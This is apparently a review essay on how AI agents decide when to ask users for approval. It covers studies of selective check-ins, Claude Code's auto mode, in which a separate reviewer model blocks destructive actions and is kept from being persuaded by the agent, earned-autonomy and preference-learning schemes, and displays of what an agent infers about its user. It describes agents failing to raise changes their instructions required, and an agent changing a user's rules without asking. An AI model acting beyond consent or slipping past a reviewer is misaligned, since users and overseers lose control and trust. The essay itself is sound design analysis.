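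A third of the participants had to approve every message, and another third could only watch while the agent sent everything itself. For the rest, the agent sent messages automatically unless a second language model detected something sensitive, in which case the agent held the message and asked the participant. Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the agent had all the information the participant had supplied, only the non-sensitive part, or none of it, which made nine groups of 50.

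People whose agent asked for approval only on sensitive messages trusted it more (by 0.49 points) and worried less about privacy (by 0.79 points) than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control (by 0.48 points, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.84), although they had less control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval tires people and shifts responsibility onto them. The agent that sent everything without asking did not differ significantly from the one that always asked. Giving an agent access to sensitive information lowered trust in every arrangement, but least when it asked only about sensitive messages.

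The evidence that people also supervised better is weak. Among participants whose agent had access to all the information, 68% of those with the selective agent recognised that it had included sensitive information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched. With 50 people in each group, those gaps amount to three and five people, which could easily be chance.

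The detector missed about one in six of the sensitive messages but raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages. People who experienced a missed warning generally trusted the agent less. When an agent checks in only selectively, users seem to learn to assume they are safe when they get no warning, so each miss does more harm than it would if they were reading everything.

Two features of the experiment probably helped. Participants learned beforehand when the agent would ask, and the rule stayed the same throughout, so the agent didn't surprise them in the way that lowered trust in Oh and colleagues' study. They could also judge the risk well, because people know which facts about themselves they would rather keep from their colleagues. Most people are less able to judge whether a command might damage a database.

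### A deployed case

Claude Code's auto mode applies the same idea to coding, with software as the reviewer. Since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

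In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A separate language model reviews actions with more potential for harm, and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the user goes back to approving actions herself.

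In the study with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer let through. These commands were plainly dangerous. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17%, or about nine. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. The reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for an action it didn't cover, as someone might treat "tidy up the ledger" as permission to delete old entries.

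Anthropic ran or commissioned these tests of its own product, and they compared the reviewer with people who click through prompts. A developer who reads each command carefully may do better than the reviewer, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Auto mode does not consider who the user is, so it does not judge her ability. For users who had been approving actions one by one, it also greatly increases the system's autonomy, and the vendor chose that increase.

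### Autonomy that the agent earns

Another approach gives an agent more authority as its performance record improves. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, apply this to one skill at a time. An agent starts by observing. With a person's permission, it then writes drafts, and the person reviews every one. At the next level, its work takes effect once the person approves it. At the highest level, it works alone and the person handles exceptions.

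After the drafting stage, a skill can move up only if its correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct, is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If the organisation has a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough of the outputs must pass that as well. A person then has to authorise the promotion, and the system records it. If corrections become too frequent or the work becomes unfamiliar, the system lowers the level by itself. This is a version of the system proposing and the user consenting, except that the system may always do less without asking. The asymmetry makes sense because Oh and colleagues' participants resented unauthorised action much more than unnecessary questions.

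The correction rate depends on the reviewer as much as on the agent. Suppose an agent always gets 10% of its outputs wrong. A fresh reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so she corrects 9% of the outputs. Three periods later she is tired and catches only 20%, so she corrects 2%. If the limit is 3%, the agent passes both tests, because its rate has fallen and is below the limit, but it hasn't improved. An agent that never needed correcting would fail, because its rate would start at zero and couldn't fall.

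Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate may mean the reviewer is careless, and they recommend monitoring engagement and occasionally planting errors. Their pilot did not test promotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and a language model scored writing quality before any person checked it.

Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, turns earned autonomy into a statistical problem with no promotion step. Each possible action x, together with its circumstances, has a score f(x) for how acceptable the user finds the risk. The chance that she approves is

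P(approve) = Φ(f(x))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any score to a probability between 0 and 1. The system can't observe f. It starts with a broad guess and revises it after each approval or refusal, assuming that similar actions have similar scores. If she lets the agent write to one folder, it becomes more confident about a neighbouring folder, and if she refuses one command that deletes data, it becomes warier of others. Old answers count for less, because her tolerance may change.

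For a new action, the system estimates a score with mean μ and uncertainty σ, which gives an approval probability of about Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)). The system acts if this probability is above an upper threshold, blocks the action if it is below a lower one, and asks the user if it is in between. Suppose μ is 1.5 and the upper threshold is 85%. If σ is 0.5, the probability is 91% and the system acts. If σ is 2, because the user has never seen anything like this action, the probability is 75% and the system asks.

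In simulation, this method decided 68% of actions without asking, and a simulated supervisor would have agreed with 97.3% of those decisions. It asked 508 questions, compared with 940 for a system that always asked. Ou also found that asking only when the system was uncertain taught it no more about the user's limits than asking at random (76.5% accuracy against 78.4%), because the system never asked again about a kind of action once it was confident about it. An agent that stops consulting a user it has underrated has the same problem, and occasional questions on settled matters would help in both cases.

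The more serious limitation is that the method predicts what the user will approve, which is a good guide to what is safe only if she can tell safe commands from dangerous ones. The paid testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. A system that learned their behaviour perfectly, with the same 85% threshold, would run those commands without asking.

Hedwig, the coding agent that learns from approvals, has a similar weakness. In Shukla and colleagues' evaluation, a simulated developer who approved at least 90% of proposals counted as wanting fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users approve enough permission prompts that they would easily meet this threshold, including those who never read the prompts. Hedwig partly remedies this with hard limits, such as never changing a certain folder, which the user writes in ordinary language and the software enforces regardless of what the agent has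 learned. The user can also withdraw a single permission without losing the rest.

Enforcement made a difference in their small test of eleven file operations. For a cautious developer, a language-model judge decided that four operations needed a check-in. Hedwig stopped at all four and at two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences in its instruction file, stopped at two and did not raise two changes that the file required it to raise. For a permissive developer, the judge required no check-ins, but Hedwig still stopped four times, while Claude Code never stopped.

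### When the user cannot judge the risk

The accountant can't tell a dangerous command from a harmless one. If she controls the setting, she will probably base it on how annoying the questions are, since she can't judge anything else about them. If the agent asks her to approve its promotion to more autonomy, she can make an informed decision about the matching rules, because she has seen and corrected that work. She has made no corrections to the Python because she couldn't, so her approval there would add nothing.

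Setting autonomy by risk protects the accountant from accidents that a stranger would recognise, such as deleting the ledger or sending it outside the firm. It does little about a wrong matching rule, because a reviewer like auto mode's treats that as an ordinary edit to a file inside the project. Anthropic lets such edits through because people can review them later in version control, which keeps a history of every change. This works for a developer who reads the history. The accountant can't read the file, so an error in it may be easy to reverse in principle and still stay there until an auditor finds it.

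A rule that sets autonomy by the risk of an action still assumes something about the user. How reversible an action is depends on whether someone will notice in time that it needs reversing, and that depends on who the user is. A vendor that sets the rule for professional programmers assumes that every user has a programmer's competence, which is wrong for an accountant.

The agent could fix this without measuring her Python skills. It could treat any change to a matching rule as consequential, however the code looks, and ask her about the effects, such as whether these fourteen open payments should now count as settled. She can answer that question, and she would probably read it, since Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than commands. For the Python itself she needs another check, such as automatic tests or a colleague who can read it. Somebody at the firm also has to decide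 which changes count as consequential, and the accountant is better placed to do that than the agent's vendor.

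## Showing the user the estimate and making changes predictable

An agent can keep adapting to the accountant with less harm to her if she can see its estimate of what she can do and knows when its behaviour is about to change. The most direct way to show her the estimate is to put it on the screen and let her correct it.

### The estimate on the screen

TalkTuner, Chen and colleagues' 2024 dashboard, showed their probes' estimates in a panel beside the chat. It gave a best guess for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%. The user could click an arrow to pin an attribute at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrote its answer to match.

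Nineteen people, 16 of them students or researchers, used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.11 out of 7) and to have the controls (6.00).

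Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had judged them correctly, and being able to fix a wrong estimate also raised trust. The controls could also lower trust, because they let people see how the chatbot treated others. A man who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to low and got an eight-day trip. A woman got better answers after pinning her gender to male, and said this made her sad. If a chatbot does give worse answers to women, a display that lowers their trust in it makes that trust better calibrated.

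The accountant could use a panel like this to dispute an estimate that would otherwise stay hidden. But TalkTuner's users knew their own age and gender, so they could tell when an estimate was wrong. An estimate of competence is harder for the user to correct, because someone who misses errors in Python often can't tell that she is missing them.

Seeing an estimate can also offend users. Five of Chen and colleagues' participants found it uncomfortable, and one admitted to feeling a little offended at being misunderstood. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied such reactions in more detail in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, using a tool that read 18 people's exported ChatGPT histories, drew conclusions about each person and linked each conclusion to the messages behind it. Participants' comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5 across the 215 conclusions they rated, but 14 of the 18 were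 uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 conclusions they found both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 for the 12 they found intrusive but unsurprising.

That pattern is a reason to tell people early what a system has concluded about them, though the evidence from the ratings is correlational. People wanted to correct false conclusions and to limit who could use some of the true ones.

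Neither study showed people an assessment of their skill at their own job, where self-threat would probably be strongest. Hiding the assessment is only a partial solution, since a change in the agent's behaviour can reveal it. It may help to show users what the agent plans to do based on the estimate instead of a grade. If the agent says "I'll ask you about matching rules and use automatic tests for the code", the accountant knows enough to object and isn't called a novice.

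### Reasons, including reasons for silence

A system can also show users its individual decisions. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that follows a person's screen, speech and clicks as they explore a website of data on fatal police use of force. Every 15 seconds it decides whether to stay silent, offer help or give it. An audit panel lists its interventions and some of the occasions when it held back, with the evidence and reason for each. Users can limit how far it may go.

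Of the 16 people who tried it, three at first took its silences for delay or for waiting to be asked, but after reading the audit they described silence as a decision. All 16 agreed that seeing these decisions helped them understand the system, though five still disagreed with a decision or part of its justification. One wanted to tell SpotMe "Don't stay silent next time", while another objected when his earlier comment seemed to influence its later behaviour. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a user's verdict on one decision separate from any change to future behaviour. An agent that checks in less after one irritated reply goes against this recommendation.

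Five participants could see what SpotMe had observed but not how it used those observations to reach a conclusion about them. One asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), a study of a product-recommendation chatbot, likewise found that exposing exact internal values did not by itself produce understanding. The accountant would learn very little from "Python: 0.23", but she could see what the agent had noticed and why it mattered from "You approved the last 60 code edits within two seconds each".

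Once people know which signals a system uses, they may start to produce them deliberately. One participant highlighted text on purpose because he knew SpotMe tracked his clicks. He did it to be understood, but a user who knows that corrections raise her rating could make needless ones, much as Tesla drivers learned to protect their scores.

Seven participants allowed direct help, four wanted SpotMe to ask first, two wanted it to stay silent, and three said it depended. Two of those three wanted direct help while the material was unfamiliar and questions once they knew it better. The participants chose their settings after about an hour on a researcher's computer, so the choices may not last.

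Silence is a different problem for the accountant, because her agent changed rules without asking her or telling her afterward. She needs a list of those rules.

### Models that students can inspect

Teaching software has long shown people estimates of their competence. *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes*, by Bull and Kay, defines an open learner model as one that lets learners see the system's representation of what they know. This may be a single mastery score or a detailed account of their misconceptions. Some models only let the learner look at the estimate, while others let her edit it directly. *Towards Mining Creative Thinking Patterns from Educational Data* (2022) describes a third design, in which she can challenge the estimate, and a tutor that disagrees asks her a question on the disputed topic.

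There is evidence that these models help people learn. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) discusses an algebra tutor by Long and Aleven in which students had to assess their own knowledge before they could see the system's assessment. Students who used it learned significantly more. The tutor also let them help choose the next problem, so the self-assessment may not explain all of the gain.

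The evidence on trust is mixed. In *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023), adolescents' trust in a maths platform rose significantly when they could steer its exercise recommendations and see the effect, though a few still doubted that it could determine their level. But *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) cites anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its assessment of them.

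These findings are compatible if people see a competence estimate as something like an exam mark. A mark that students can rewrite loses its value, but they may still want to see it and appeal against it. By that reasoning, the accountant should be able to correct facts that she knows, such as never having used Python, and to challenge the agent's record of her reviews by showing what she can do. The comparison is limited because students expect assessment and want to improve, while an accountant who asked for a script has not agreed to be assessed or to work on her skills.

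### Asking about experience

An agent could avoid much of the guessing by asking the user what she has done before. Guesses from past conversations are often poor. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had people judge 1,983 statements about users that a language model had extracted from conversations. In 54% of the 1,225 doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. In another 16% it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, for example by treating the work history in a fictional cover letter as the user's own. An agent could similarly conclude from one question about an error message that the accountant is a Python developer.

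A second model was trained to flag weakly supported statements so that the first model could revise them. In a test on 250 statements, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to above 90%. Some of that gain may come from vaguer wording, which is easier to accept but less useful.

Two questions would be more useful to the accountant's agent: who at the firm decides how payments match invoices, and whether she has ever read or changed Python code. She would answer that she decides and that she has never read or changed any. The agent could then treat her as an expert on the matching rules and a novice in Python, and choose its questions accordingly. Unlike PASSING's questions, which test knowledge, these ask about her experience.

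Answers that depend on the task should expire when the task changes. If she next asks for a payroll script, somebody else may decide the rules, so the agent has to ask the first question again. Her answer about Python still holds, at least for a while. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, argue for similar limits on stored preferences and permissions. In one of their examples, a traveller pays with her personal card because the company account is unavailable, and repeated acceptance turns the workaround into a habit. They suggest that, once the account works again, the agent ask whether to switch back. *SPEAR* is a position paper that offers examples but doesn't test its proposals.

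Users may overstate their skill, as the novices in Ma and colleagues' study overstated how closely they supervise, and they have a motive to do so if the agent restricts novices. But their answers can be useful even when many of them exaggerate. Suppose half of all users catch 90% of errors in code and half catch 20%, and that all the able users and 40% of the weak ones say they can review code. A user who says yes then has a 71% chance of being able, and her expected catch rate is 70%. A user who says no is certainly weak. So the agent can act on a "no" at once and treat a "yes" as a starting point, to check against the errors she catches. When an uncaught error would be serious, the agent shouldn't rely on a "yes" alone. Asking users what they have done also leaves less room for exaggeration than asking them to rate themselves from one to five.

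### Whether the display matches the behaviour

A display is only useful if it shows what drives the system. Chen and colleagues used one set of probes to read the user's attributes and another to steer the model. The reading probes identified attributes slightly more accurately, but the steering probes were better at changing the model's answers. GPT-4 could tell which kind of user a steered answer was meant for in 93% to 100% of cases with the steering probes, compared with 80% to 93% with the reading probes. The arrows therefore changed a slightly different quantity from the one the panel showed. There was some sign that the panel still tracked the chatbot's behaviour. For instance, when it wrongly showed a man as a woman, the chatbot was also suggesting dresses to him.

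Later tools have the same weakness. Monteiro and colleagues displayed their own software's conclusions, which may differ from anything ChatGPT uses. In SpotMe's audit, a language model writes an explanation for the user, which Khan and colleagues don't present as a trace of the model's reasoning. SpotMe's limits are more dependable than its explanations. The software removes a user's speech from the model's input if she turns off the microphone, and it blocks any intervention above her cap.

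Users can't tell whether the displayed estimate affects the agent's behaviour from how much control they feel they have. Khan and colleagues cite earlier research in which controls that changed nothing still increased people's sense of control. A developer has to change the displayed value and check whether the behaviour changes too. If the accountant changes "doesn't read Python" to "reads Python" and the agent's check-ins stay the same, the panel doesn't control them. An agent that stores a number and applies a rule to it can easily pass this test, because the panel can show that number. A language model that decides for itself when to ask may have no such number.

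### Announcing a change

Even an accurate panel won't help a user who isn't looking at it when the agent changes its behaviour. Announcements of changes have to be specific and come in advance. A general warning did not stop users from losing trust in Halvachi and colleagues' smart home, and users lost trust in Oh and colleagues' calendar agent even though it reported its unapproved booking immediately.

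The accountant's agent could write: "You've approved 39 of my last 40 small rule changes. From Monday I'd like to make changes affecting less than £50 myself and list them for you every Friday. Shall I, or should I keep asking?" This message gives her a reason she can check against the record, and she can keep working as she does now until she agrees. She also needs a way to undo the change, such as a link in each Friday list that restores the old arrangement, and the agent shouldn't propose the same change again a week later.

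Ending an adaptation needs as much care as starting one. Feigh and colleagues note that designers have thought more about what starts an adaptation than about how long it should last and what should end it, even though autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have contributed to accidents. Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012) included the ending in their design in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*. They use "etiquette" to mean behaving in ways that others will understand and find appropriate in the situation.

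Their system managed a soldier's radio messages. When sensors on the head and chest indicated a high workload, it sent low-priority messages to a handheld screen as text. It returned to audio only after the workload had fallen and the soldier had read the waiting messages and pressed a button to confirm it. Without that rule, he might have heard a new message before reading the ones that explained it, and switching with every fluctuation in workload could have confused him.

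Eight volunteers without military experience tested it outdoors, playing platoon leaders with up to five tasks at once. Under a heavy load, they kept more accurate counts and directed their squads more accurately with the system than without it. However, they ignored the diverted messages and scored 0% when asked about them afterwards, compared with 30% when they had heard the messages on the radio. Dorneich and colleagues did not compare their rule for switching back with a simpler one, and their results concern performance and workload, so the study is stronger evidence for managing interruptions than for the particular etiquette.

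### After a mistake

Sometimes the user will discover that the agent has already changed without notice. In Oh and colleagues' study, trust had recovered only partly by the last rating, three simulated days after the lapse, so the study can't show whether it would have recovered fully after a month. They varied only how far the agent went on its own, so the study also can't show whether an apology or an explanation would have helped.

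An apology alone probably does little to restore trust. If a careless agent apologises as readily as a dependable one, the apology is no evidence of which one the user has. An explanation helps more than an apology if it lets her predict the next lapse, for example by telling her that the agent had counted her approvals of layout changes as approvals of rule changes. The strongest repair removes the agent's discretion. If the software now blocks every change to the rules file until the accountant approves it, as Hedwig's hard limits would, she can rely on being asked even if she still thinks the agent careless. This rightly restores her reliance on one function without changing her trust in the agent's judgement.

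### Switching less often

Announcements stop working if there are too many. Suppose the agent consults the accountant whenever it estimates that she would catch at least 40% of errors, and its successive estimates are 38%, 42%, 39% and 43%. It would start without consulting her and then switch three times, although her ability may not have changed at all.

Two thresholds prevent the agent from switching back and forth. The agent starts consulting her only when the estimate rises above 0.5, and stops only when the estimate falls below 0.3. With the same four estimates, the agent never switches. Thermostats use a similar gap to keep a boiler from repeatedly turning on and off.

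This makes the agent slower to respond when the user really does change. Suppose the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, and a reviewer who used to catch 90% of errors becomes tired and catches 20%. On average, the agent's estimate of her falls below 0.4 after 12 wrong plans and below 0.3 after 19. If one plan in ten is wrong, those seven extra wrong plans take about 70 decisions to appear, and the agent keeps consulting her until then. In the check-in example, where a correct job is worth 1, each of these consultations loses 0.10, or about 7 in total.

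A user whose ability settles inside the gap may be left indefinitely with the setting meant for the other side of 0.4. In the same example, this loses at most 0.05 per decision. If the penalty for an uncaught error is 20 instead of 4, the wrong setting loses about 0.21 per decision when the user's ability is 0.1 from the threshold, so the gap should be narrower when errors are serious.

The gap can be wider on one side. People forgive an unnecessary question more readily than an unauthorised action, so the agent could start asking when the estimate passes 0.4 and stop only when it falls below 0.3. With the four estimates above, it would switch once, to asking.

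Damping makes changes rarer but no easier to see. A switch after six stable months may do more harm than one that comes every week, because the accountant will have arranged her work around the old behaviour. She still needs the notice, and she is more likely to read it if it is her first in months.
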